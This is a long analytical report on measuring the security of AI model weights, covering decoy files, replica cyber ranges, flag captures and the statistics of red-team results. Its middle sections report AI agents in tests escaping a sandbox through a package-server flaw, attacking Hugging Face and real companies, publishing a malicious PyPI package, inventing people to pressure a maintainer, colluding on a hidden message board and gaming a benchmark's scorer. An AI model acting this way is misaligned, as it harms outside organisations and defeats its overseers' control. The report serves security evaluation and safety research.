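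Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but they hit the copy. Across all the defended tests, it reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In one run it identified a leaked password as a decoy, then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Opus never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, but the two attackers had different instructions and software, so the difference can't be attributed to the model's judgment alone. A control team that uses AI agents as testers should therefore check the captured file rather than rely on the agent's report.

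### Who knows that the file is fake

A red team that knows which file is the decoy doesn't have to search for it or decide whether it is genuine. The team may also take risks that a thief with one chance at a valuable model would avoid. Participants in the Tularosa study received a much vaguer warning, so its effects are a poor guide to how such a team would behave.

Not telling the red team which file is the decoy makes the search more realistic, but testers may then copy the real weights, which the decoy was meant to prevent. The control team could approve each file before transfer, but a refusal would reveal which file was real. It is therefore hard to show in one test both that skilled attackers mistake the decoy for the real weights and that they can copy it out of the system.

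Defenders who know about the decoy can distort the test result in either direction, by watching the file more closely than the real weights or by dismissing an alarm because the file is worthless. Keeping the decoy secret is difficult if it also serves as a permanent alarm, since the people who respond to its alerts need to know what it is. A new decoy known only to the control team would avoid this problem, provided that its appearance in storage doesn't give it away.

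### What ordinary networks can't settle

No attacker in these experiments had to tell fake weights from real ones. Tularosa's decoys were whole machines that nobody could enter, and the AI agents faced fake services, keys and web pages. An intruder in a weight store has other clues, such as file sizes, the times of past reads, and the settings that determine which model the servers load. These may make a decoy file easier to recognise than a decoy machine, but it is not known how many intruders would check them.

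The experiments also don't cover long transfers. Tularosa's participants worked for a day at a time, and the AI agents in Roh and colleagues' study had at most about 25 minutes per task. A thief who needs 27 days to move a model has plenty of time to become suspicious, test the part already copied and start again with another file. A decoy that fools a red team for an afternoon might therefore be discovered before the transfer ends.

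## How closely do replica environments match production clusters?

A decoy file is placed among real machines and colleagues, whereas a replica environment copies these too or leaves them out. The best records of what replicas get right and wrong come from tests of AI agents, including several in 2026 that began in a simulated network but reached the systems of real organisations.

### Building a range

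A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Its builders usually design the attack before the network. They choose an objective, such as a protected database, and work backwards to a chain of weaknesses that leads to it, perhaps a reused password followed by an account with too many permissions. Then they create and connect virtual machines, fill them with invented employees and documents, plant the weaknesses and hide a flag at the end of the chain. Because the machines are virtual, the builders can save the finished range and restore it before every attempt, so each attacker faces the same network.

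Engineers mostly set up large clusters with scripts and configuration files, so a developer could replicate its own weight storage by running the same files on a few spare machines. This would give a small copy with the same account permissions, key system and job scheduler. The copy would include any of the real system's mistakes that are in the files, but not changes that an engineer made by hand during an outage and never wrote down.

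An attack path that testers find in a copy made from production files probably exists in the real cluster too, whereas a purpose-built range contains the paths its builders put there. The published tests of AI agents discussed here use purpose-built environments, so they are better evidence about what attackers can do than about any particular network.

### What the builders leave out

A missing feature can help the attacker, hinder the attacker, or do both.

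| What the replica lacks | How this makes an attack easier | How this makes an attack harder |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of machines | There are fewer places to search for the weights | There are fewer machines on which somebody forgot to fix a flaw |
| Years of accumulated exceptions | The network is tidy and quick to understand | Old accounts, outdated services and temporary shortcuts are missing |
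| Live users | Nobody notices a strange job or a slow server | There are no ordinary logins and transfers to hide among |
| Active defenders | Noisy methods cost nothing | Defenders can't make a mistake that lets the intruder back in |
| Staff | Nobody refuses a suspicious request | Nobody falls for one |
| Partners' systems | No outside company raises the alarm | There is no detour through a supplier or cloud company |

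A replica probably helps the attacker most by having no defenders, and probably hinders the attacker most by lacking the exceptions found in a production cluster. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, a model found one such exception in a misconfigured cloud system, which let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The attack chained five independent steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers could follow the path but considered it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. People building a replica can't deliberately include a flaw like this if nobody has thought of it.

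Replicas also tend to be short-lived and unattended. In one test that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. In another, the agent accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's, and nobody was there to repair it. The 27-day transfer in the earlier example wouldn't finish in environments like these.

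### AI agents on the UK institute's tests

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) came closer to testing weight theft than most tests of AI agents. Its 86 tasks covered the abilities a model would need to copy itself without permission: obtaining money and computing power, exfiltrating weights, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it running. Models from early 2025 could exfiltrate weights under simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably.

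Those scores are out of date because models have improved enormously, but the limitation of the design still applies. An agent that gets a file past a simple barrier in a separate task hasn't had to break into a company, search thousands of machines for the file, or keep a transfer going for weeks.

AISI's cyber ranges test whether an agent can chain many attack steps together. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attempt brought roughly the same gain in performance, with no levelling off. A failed run may therefore mean only that the model had too little computing power.

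The corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish, in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May, Mythos Preview had also completed the industrial range, becoming the first model to complete both. Anthropic has built stronger models since, so these results are best read as a minimum for what models can now do.

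In a statement about its Mythos Preview test, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said that the model was "explicitly directed and given network access" and that the networks it attacked were vulnerable. The runs also began after the attacker had gained a first foothold. AISI has cautioned that its ranges lack the active defenders that many real networks have.

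The absence of defenders could matter a great deal over 32 steps. If defenders had a 2 percent chance of stopping the agent at each step, independently of the others, an otherwise perfect attack would succeed 52 percent of the time. At 5 percent a step, it would succeed 19 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and a real agent might change its methods to avoid notice, which it has no reason to do on a range without defenders.

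### How tests reached real organisations

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations. The agents had reached the internet in a different way in each case.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a program that fetched packages for them. They exploited a flaw in Artifactory that its makers didn't know about, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks.

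The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets there, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared notes on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

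Anthropic's agents had no barrier to break. They were attempting capture-the-flag tasks on a range that the testing firm Irregular had built, and Anthropic's instructions told them that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs:

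- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't capture its flag, found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and took credentials and user data from it in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 read fictional instructions that told staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.
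- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic added an incident from January that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. In between, it entered an outside organisation's machine, found a password in a file and used it to become an administrator. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

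AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

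| Test | Route to the internet | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | An unknown flaw in the package software | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents |
| Anthropic's runs on Irregular's range | A connection that neither company knew was open | Anthropic's review of old transcripts |
| AISI's range runs | Access that AISI had deliberately allowed | An alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from |

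Only the first row is evidence that agents can defeat isolation that is in place. The second shows that nobody had checked whether the isolation existed. AISI's sandbox worked as designed, since the agents didn't break out of it or attack AISI's other systems. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, drew much the same distinctions in Scientific American, which also mentions a Meta model that got internet access through a testing error. Martin saw the lack of monitoring as the common failure. AISI had general security monitoring, but the alert came on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began.

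### What the agents met outside

The same incidents provide unplanned evidence of how well skills practised on a range carry over to real systems. OpenAI concluded that the long, multi-step attacks AISI had measured on its ranges work in real settings. This is hard to dispute because the agents at Hugging Face chained unknown flaws and stolen credentials across systems whose source code they had never seen.

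In some ways, the real systems were easier to attack than a carefully built range. Anthropic's models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. In the PyPI case, all 15 systems that installed the malicious package apparently belonged to security companies that routinely examine new software. One company's scanner leaked a password that let Mythos 5 into that company's live database, a weakness that a range builder would have had little reason to give a security company.

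OpenAI's research cluster had exceptions of the kind that replicas tend to lack. According to OpenAI, many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. In June, agents used it with an old part of the login system to make themselves administrators. In July, other agents took control of a machine through a recent, publicly known flaw in the operating system, and agents in a separate run became administrators of a whole cluster. OpenAI used this infrastructure to train and test models, so it resembles a cluster that holds model weights more closely than any of the ranges do.

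The defenders there were also real, and their record was mixed. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the network. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken it over. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Within two days, agents had found another way out. The first response shows that even when a test has real defenders, they may treat an alarm as harmless because they know it comes from a test.

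Real environments also stopped attacks that might have worked on a cyber range. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour. Email providers and phone checks delayed Mythos 5 for most of its run. The maintainer in AISI's case rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI still thought the attack was narrowly avoided in several cases, because stopping it depended on somebody being alert.

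None of this gives a success rate for attacks on weight storage. Most of the agents could look for a victim anywhere on the internet, and a search of 9,000 targets is likely to find one with poor security. A thief who wants a particular model, however, has to get into one of the few places that hold it. The amounts of data were also small. One OpenAI agent downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes, about 1/2,700 the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples.

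### Acting on a target that seems fake

Unlike people on a red team, an AI agent may not know whether it is attacking a replica. In July, Anthropic thought the models involved in its incidents would probably have held back if they had understood that their targets were real, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September it withdrew that judgment because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

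During an incident, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence it had seen, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the evidence to be from real systems in only about 1 percent of its actions.

Anthropic then restarted the models from points in the original records, changed the evidence they saw, and counted how often they continued.

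| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the malicious package | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It mentioned that they might be real in 88 percent of cases instead of 11, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45 percent) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22 percent of cases it looked for a simulated one |
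| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5 percent of cases |
| Internal research model | The company's details made to look fictional | It never stopped |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | It acted against the site in 69 percent of cases |
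| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a business several years old | 67 percent |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23 percent, nearly all of it reading only |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never did |

Believing that a target is fake can change what an agent does, but mild hints that the target was real made little difference, and for Opus 4.7, whether it had permission mattered much more than whether the target was real. These tests restarted the model in the middle of an attack, so it may have continued what it was already doing. A reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

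Anthropic also rebuilt the situation from scratch in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. Since it was, the model may have noticed real flaws in the simulation or may have been making excuses, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A language model wrote messages for the simulated people, and Anthropic suspects that some of these messages read that way.

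It is less clear what the agents believed in the British case. AISI wrote in August that the evidence was mixed, and that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far it took the situation for a fictional test. An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), found that models could tell tests from real use when asked to, but not reliably when the test imitated real working conditions more closely. A good enough replica may therefore reduce the problem, at least for the models in that study.

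In a test of weight security, a difference in caution probably matters more than a difference in willingness. The red team has permission to attack both the replica and the real cluster, and a thief doesn't care about permission. But an intruder in a production cluster has to worry about every alarm, while a tester in an unwatched replica can scan every machine at full speed and crash a server without losing anything. None of these experiments involved human testers, but it would be surprising if people were as careful in a copy as in the real system.

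Agents that know they are in a test may also focus on the scoring. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents, many of which had accidentally received impossible tasks, put most of their joint effort into deceiving the scoring system. Even the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, and agents joined it although they recognised it was outside their task. A thief has no scorer to deceive, so this behaviour is weak evidence of how a theft would go.

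### From a path in the replica to a path in production

A replica is useful for showing that a particular attack works. If testers complete the earlier job-scheduler attack in the copy, the developer learns that its steps fit together, how long they take, and which conditions to look for in the real cluster. The developer can then look up those conditions instead of estimating the odds that they match. If the attack depends on five settings, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being the same in production, all five match only 59 percent of the time (0.9^5).

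A purpose-built range can't measure how often such a path exists in real networks. Mythos Preview finished the chain in three of ten attempts in April, which suggests roughly a 30 percent chance of success when the chain is known to exist. Before allowing for defenders, the chance of success by that route against a randomly chosen network would be about 6 percent if one in five real networks had a comparable chain, and 30 percent if they all did. Real networks also have other routes that the range doesn't include.

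A success in a replica also counts only if it came from the attack itself. Within hours of setting up their message board, OpenAI's agents had worked out the formula that generated ExploitGym's flags and could produce the right one for any task without exploiting the intended flaw. They hesitated to submit these flags only because they wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. A control team that uses flags in a replica should therefore make each one random and check its own logs to confirm how the agent obtained it.

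Even a copy made from production files goes out of date when the real cluster changes. On 19 July, agents in one of OpenAI's test runs became administrators of Artifactory using signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of its storage that anyone could read. A perfect replica made in early May would not have contained that material.

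## What does capturing a stand-in prove, and what does failing to capture it prove?

A test on the real cluster avoids the problem of an outdated copy, but the developer still has to interpret the result. The flag matters only because the developer uses it to judge whether a thief could take the model, which the developer can't safely observe directly.

### What a flag measures

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) applies this idea to a capture-the-flag game for language models. The researchers hid a secret in each model's instructions, told the model to protect it, and counted a capture only if the output contained the exact secret. Checking for an exact match took no judgment, so each capture proved that a model had put a user's request above its instructions at least once. The game couldn't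 show how the models behave in real applications, and it missed secrets that the models leaked in paraphrase.

If a flag in a weight store is a random string and the testers return it, they almost certainly read it. This proves that these testers could read this file from their starting point, with the time and methods they had. It doesn't establish whether a thief could take a different file billions of times larger, such as the weights.

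*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends checking three other kinds of validity. Internal validity concerns whether something else, such as a tip-off to the defenders, explains the result. External validity concerns whether the result holds for other attackers, other systems or a later date. Conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the conclusion, and it is the only one of the four that researchers can repair after collecting the data. A developer that has overstated its result can correct its analysis later, but if testers only read a string, reanalysing the data won't show whether they could also have completed a transfer.

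Other security measurements have similar problems. *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (2021) reports that hardly any security indicator has solid theory or evidence for the correlation it claims, and that many lack a clear unit or a reference value for comparison. A developer's report of "three of eight flags captured" has both problems, since there is no standard flag and no known relation between flags captured and thefts.

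### Reaching the weights and getting them out

A theft over the network requires two things, so its probability is a product:

chance of theft = chance of reaching usable weights × chance of moving them out unseen, once there

"Usable" means the thief can read the weights, which may require a key. "Unseen" means nobody notices in time to stop the transfer. The chance of an unseen exit applies to attackers who have already reached the weights, given the access they gained and any alarms they set off on the way. The formula therefore holds whether or not the two chances are independent.

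Testers stop at the flag, so the result gives information only about the chance of reaching the weights. Even that information is incomplete if the weights are encrypted but the flag is not.

Other evidence covers only the step of moving the weights out. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief already controls the server and can read the weights. Their 83 percent success rate for a 185-day transfer would have to be multiplied by the chance of getting that far to give the chance of a theft.

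RAND suggests two ways for developers at SL4 to test whether information can leave the protected system. In one, a team starts at the server that stores the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out. In the other, sometimes called blue-dye testing, software inside the system repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If the software makes contact, that proves the isolation has a gap, but a gap that lets out a short message may be too slow or too closely watched to let out a whole model.

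Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that organisations sometimes say their red teams always get in but are always detected. These organisations are claiming that an attacker would probably reach their assets but almost never leave unseen. Nevo objected that clients often judge red teams by how far they get, which gives the teams little reason to hide. The organisations may have learned only that they can catch people who aren't trying hard to stay unnoticed.

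### A lesson from drug trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they can't wait to see whether a drug prevents deaths. They may instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, they should show that the surrogate is strongly associated with the real outcome and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate closely tracks its effect on the outcome. Pooled randomised trials provide evidence of the second relationship for blood pressure and deaths.

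*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes a stricter condition from one statistical approach: any treatment that affects the real outcome must also affect the surrogate. Flags fail this condition. If a developer cuts its egress limit by 90%, theft becomes much harder, but testers capture the flag as often as before. Captures can also fall without the weights becoming any safer, as when the developer moves the flag to a better-guarded folder. A developer that judged its security spending by captured flags would therefore favour the new folder over the egress limit.

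The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, evidently not counting leaks like those at Meta and Mistral. Outsiders therefore can't check whether developers that lose more flags in tests also have more models stolen.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for research into whether security assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors agree, and whether organisations with good scores have fewer incidents. A developer could study agreement between assessors without waiting for a theft by having two red teams pursue the same flags separately. If one team captured most of the flags and the other captured none, each team's result would depend as much on the choice of team as on the security of the weights.

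### The case that flags exaggerate the danger

Most of the opportunities to catch a thief come after the testers stop. Reading a short string may leave a single line in a log, but copying two terabytes under an egress limit can take weeks. Testers who are about to finish can also take a risk that would prevent a thief from completing those weeks of copying.

The difference could be large. Suppose testers capture a flag in 40 percent of exercises, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing a thief on each day of the 27-day transfer from the earlier example. If the weights were as easy to reach as the flag, 40 percent of thieves would reach them, but only 25 percent of those would finish the transfer, so the chance of theft would be 10 percent.

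But the flag test didn't measure the 5 percent figure. At the 1 percent assumed earlier, 76 percent of those thieves would finish, and the chance of theft would be about 30 percent. A developer that has never tested a long transfer doesn't know which figure is closer. The break-in may also make it easier to get the weights out, because an intruder who gained administrator access to read the storage may be able to raise a software limit on outgoing data or turn off an alarm.

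RAND gives another reason not to excuse a captured flag. At SL3, a developer should have two independent layers of security, each able to hold even if the other fails completely. Reviewers test each layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This rule is deliberately strict because an attacker might know of an unpublished flaw in the remaining layer, and the developer would have no other layer to stop them.

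What a developer could prove in its defence is also limited. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure. It follows that nobody can refute a claim that some condition is sufficient for insecurity, such as "Anyone who can read this flag could steal the model." If the testers read the flag and then fail to get a decoy out, they have shown only that they failed, and another team might have succeeded.

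The argument about exaggeration is therefore right that the headline "Red team reached the weight store" doesn't mean thieves could have taken the model. The two events may have very different probabilities. But the argument is no reason to leave the route to the flag open.

### The case that flags understate the danger

Thieves can keep trying for longer than a test lasts. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a computer assurance conference, describes an experiment in which researchers from Chalmers University in Sweden measured security by the effort needed to break in. They had students attack a system, and the time taken per breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long the attackers have already been trying.

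If the same pattern held for a weight store that takes 24 weeks to reach on average, a twelve-week test would end without a capture 61 percent of the time. An equally skilled thief who attacked the same system for a year would fail only 11 percent of the time. The pattern may not hold for a large company, where attackers learn as they go and defenders change the system, but the difference in time would still matter.

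Thieves can also bribe and threaten people, and some have far more resources than any testing firm. Gekker and colleagues think commercial red teams can imitate criminals and some leading state-backed groups, but that no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states. They add that clients often give red teams too little money or forbid too many methods, which creates a false sense of security. Their paper discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could profit from stricter requirements. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes how hard it is to simulate a motivated state's effort and resources.

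A developer also faces more than one attack. If each serious attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a single red team would most likely fail, but there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeded.

But testers also have advantages that many thieves lack. They don't risk prison, and RAND suggests giving SL3 testers designs, code, employee credentials and any other access that lets them test another part of the system. Nevo suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that a developer could cheaply imitate a stronger attacker by giving the testers privileges. For instance, the testers might get three cards, each letting them declare that they have overcome a difficult system, as if they had a zero-day for it.

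Nevo argued that if the testers succeed with such help, the developer can't dismiss the result by saying a real attacker would have lacked it. The developer gave them the cards because it thought a capable attacker would have the equivalent. It could still fairly say that the result proves less about a criminal gang with no zero-days. If the testers use all three cards and fail, the result is evidence only about attackers with about three zero-days. Outsiders don't know how many a leading intelligence service would be willing to use against one model.

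The arguments that these tests exaggerate risk and that they understate it mostly concern different results, so they don't cancel out. A captured flag may exaggerate the chance of a complete theft, but the testers' limits make the capture more worrying, since a stronger attacker could probably have done the same. If the testers fail to capture the flag, those limits are a reason to doubt that the weights are safe.

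### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs ten exercises in which a red team starts outside the network, and the team captures the flag in four. The developer also runs ten assumed-breach tests, in which the testers start with access to the weight store and try to send out as much dummy data as the model contains. They succeed undetected in one. These numbers are invented and assume more repetition than is usual. According to *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021), red-team exercises are typically run only once, which rules out statistical inference, and their results depend heavily on the testers' skill.

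The developer's best estimates are a 40 percent chance of reaching the weights and a 10 percent chance of getting them out undetected. If the two are independent, the chance of theft is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent.

The chances of reaching the weights and of getting data out unseen may well not be independent, because the control team gave the assumed-breach testers their access. A thief would arrive after a break-in that might have alerted the defenders, or by a route that also makes leaving easier. For example, a thief might be able to reach the weights on four of ten typical occasions and get data out unseen on one. A theft could succeed only if that one occasion is among the four, so the chance of theft could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent.

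Either extreme could happen. Both the break-in and the transfer would be easier during a holiday week with few defenders on duty. The job scheduler's account from the earlier example could have a similar effect if it can read the storage and regularly moves large files. But if every way in sets off an alarm that keeps the defenders watchful for a month, a transfer might go unnoticed only when nobody has broken in.

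The calculation so far has treated 40 and 10 percent as the true rates, but ten tests are too few to estimate either rate precisely. With the standard exact method for such counts, the 95 percent confidence interval is 12 to 74 percent for four captures in ten tests, and 0.3 to 45 percent for one unseen exit in ten.

| Treatment of the test results | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Rates exact, reaching and leaving independent | 4% |
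| Rates exact, relation between them unknown | 0 to 10% |
| Rates uncertain, reaching and leaving independent | 0.03 to 33% |
| Rates uncertain, relation between them unknown | 0 to 45% |

The last two rows have about 90 percent confidence instead of 95, because either of the underlying intervals could be wrong. Even the widest range applies only to attackers like the testers. A developer that published "4 percent" alone would give a false impression of precision. It would still have learned from the tests that the weights are probably not hard for such attackers to reach, so much of its security depends on an exit that it has tested only ten times.

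### Ten tests without a capture

Now suppose the red team captures nothing in ten independent exercises. The best estimate of its success rate is zero, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 26 percent. A team with a 26 percent chance of success each time would fail all ten times with a probability of 0.74^10, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make ten failures even less likely, so the developer can rule it out at that level of confidence.

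If none of n tests captures the stand-in, the upper limit on the chance of capture per test, at 95 percent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After one test, the limit is 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. Lowering it to 5 percent takes 59 tests without a capture, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. At the twelve-week minimum for European bank tests, running 59 tests one after another would take more than 13 years.

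A developer may need less certainty than this for some claims. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, but gives no number for "likely". If it means more than half the time, five failed attempts to capture the stand-in are enough to support the claim for attackers like the testers, since the upper limit on their success rate is then 45 percent. Few people would accept a limit that high for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

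*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the same arithmetic for tests of AI models' behaviour and warns that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each guided by the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Likewise, a red team that tries two hundred routes to a flag over twelve weeks has completed one test.

Ten exercises by the same team may also provide less evidence than ten independent ones, because the team has the same blind spots each time. If the correlation between results is a modest 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of exercises by 1.9, so ten count as about five. The upper limit then rises from 26 to about 43 percent, although Kaur treats this correction as only a rough guide.

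A failed test is also more reassuring if the testers would usually succeed against a weak system. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its weight store is weak. If the testers would capture the flag in 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of strong ones, one failed test lowers the chance of weakness to 10 percent. If they would capture it in only 30 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of strong ones, the chance of weakness falls only to 44 percent.

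To estimate the testers' success rate against weak systems, the developer needs what Kaur calls a positive control, a case where the weakness is known to exist. Companies that test models' behaviour build such controls routinely but almost never report the results. In a test of weight security, the control team could plant a realistic route in a replica and see whether the testers find it. Without such a control, testers who fail to capture the stand-in may have faced a strong store or may simply be weak.

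By the same reasoning, capturing a flag in a folder open to every engineer is weak evidence, because testers would capture it whether the system was weak or strong.

### When defenders know the flags

A measure of security tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may optimise for what auditors check instead of strengthening their defences, a pattern they trace to the economist Charles Goodhart.

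Suppose the defenders in the worked example learn that the control team always puts the flag in the same folder. They add an alarm to that folder and remove most people's access to it, and captures fall from four in ten to one in ten. The estimated chance of theft falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, but the real weights, in the folder next to it, are as exposed as before. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a security team starts with the weaknesses listed in the last report, and the flag's folder is usually one of them.

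Genuine repairs also make results harder to combine. A developer should close the routes its testers find, but ten exercises with repairs in between test ten slightly different systems. If all four captures came in the first five exercises and the developer then fixed the cause, the last five are a better guide to its present security, though a less precise one than ten tests of the same system would be. Those five contain no captures, which gives an upper limit of 45 percent on the capture rate.

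*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that every security claim has a lifetime and applies to a particular system and model of attack. A developer therefore leaves out part of the claim if it publishes a result without the date, the systems covered and the attackers imitated.

### What each result allows a developer to claim

Some tests support no claim. If the logs for the weight store were switched off, for example, a lack of alerts doesn't show that the testers avoided detection. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) states that an unobservable or inconclusive test is not evidence that a control worked or failed.

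Kaur proposes a "claims ladder" that matches the size of a model evaluation to the strongest statement it supports. The table below does something similar for tests of weight security. In the table, "such attackers" means people with the testers' skill, time, permitted methods and starting access. Every claim applies to the system as it was on the day of the test.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports | What remains unknown |
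|---|---|---|
| Flag captured on the real system, no alarm | Such attackers can reach this place unnoticed | Whether they could read the weights and get them out |
| Flag captured, but defenders noticed | Such attackers can reach this place, and the defenders can detect this approach | Whether defenders would notice a quieter thief, or stop one in time |
| Flag captured with a leg-up or special privileges | Attackers who have that help can reach this place | How hard the help would be to get |
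| Flag captured in a replica | The attack works in the copy | Whether the same route exists in production |
| Correct hash of a random block of unencrypted weights | Such attackers can read at least part of the real weights | Whether they could move the whole model out unseen |
| Flag not captured in one test | This team didn't reach it in the time allowed | Almost everything about the success rate, which could be as high as 95% |
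| Flag not captured in ten independent tests | Such attackers succeed at most about 26% of the time, at 95% confidence | How stronger attackers would do, and whether other routes exist |
| Full-size dummy data leaves unseen in an assumed-breach test | Someone with this access can move that much data out | How likely a thief is to get this access |
| Defenders stop the dummy transfer | The defenders can stop this kind of transfer | Whether they would stop a slower or compressed one, or one by another route |
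| Testers start outside and get a realistic full-size decoy out unseen | Such attackers could probably steal a model with the same protection | How often they would succeed |
| Logs missing, test halted early, or testers avoided a suspected trap | None | Whether the defences work |

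## How could a test come closer to a real theft without endangering the weights?

To support the strongest claims in that table, a test has to move a full-size file across the real network boundary. A developer can do this without letting a usable copy of its model leave the network. The file can contain random data, encrypted weights or a model whose loss would do little harm, and one team can break in and another can move the data out.

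### Random data beside the real weights

The simplest design uses a file of random numbers as large as the model. The control team gives it the layout of a real weight file and puts it in the storage that holds the weights, with the same permissions and approval rules. The testers then have to get it to a server on the internet, and the control team doesn't open a route for them. If the cluster blocks all outgoing traffic and the testers find no way around the block, their failure to get the file out is the result of the test.

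The stand-in data has to resist compression because the test measures how many bytes the testers can move. Some storage and network equipment compresses data automatically, so two terabytes of zeros might cross the boundary as only a few gigabytes. Random data resists compression, and it also looks much like what defenders would see if a thief encrypted the weights before sending them.

The control team can generate the file from a short secret key, which lets it check any block later without storing a second copy. But anyone with the key can generate the whole file, so if the control team left the key on the cluster, testers could send out the 32-byte key instead of the two-terabyte file and recreate the file elsewhere.

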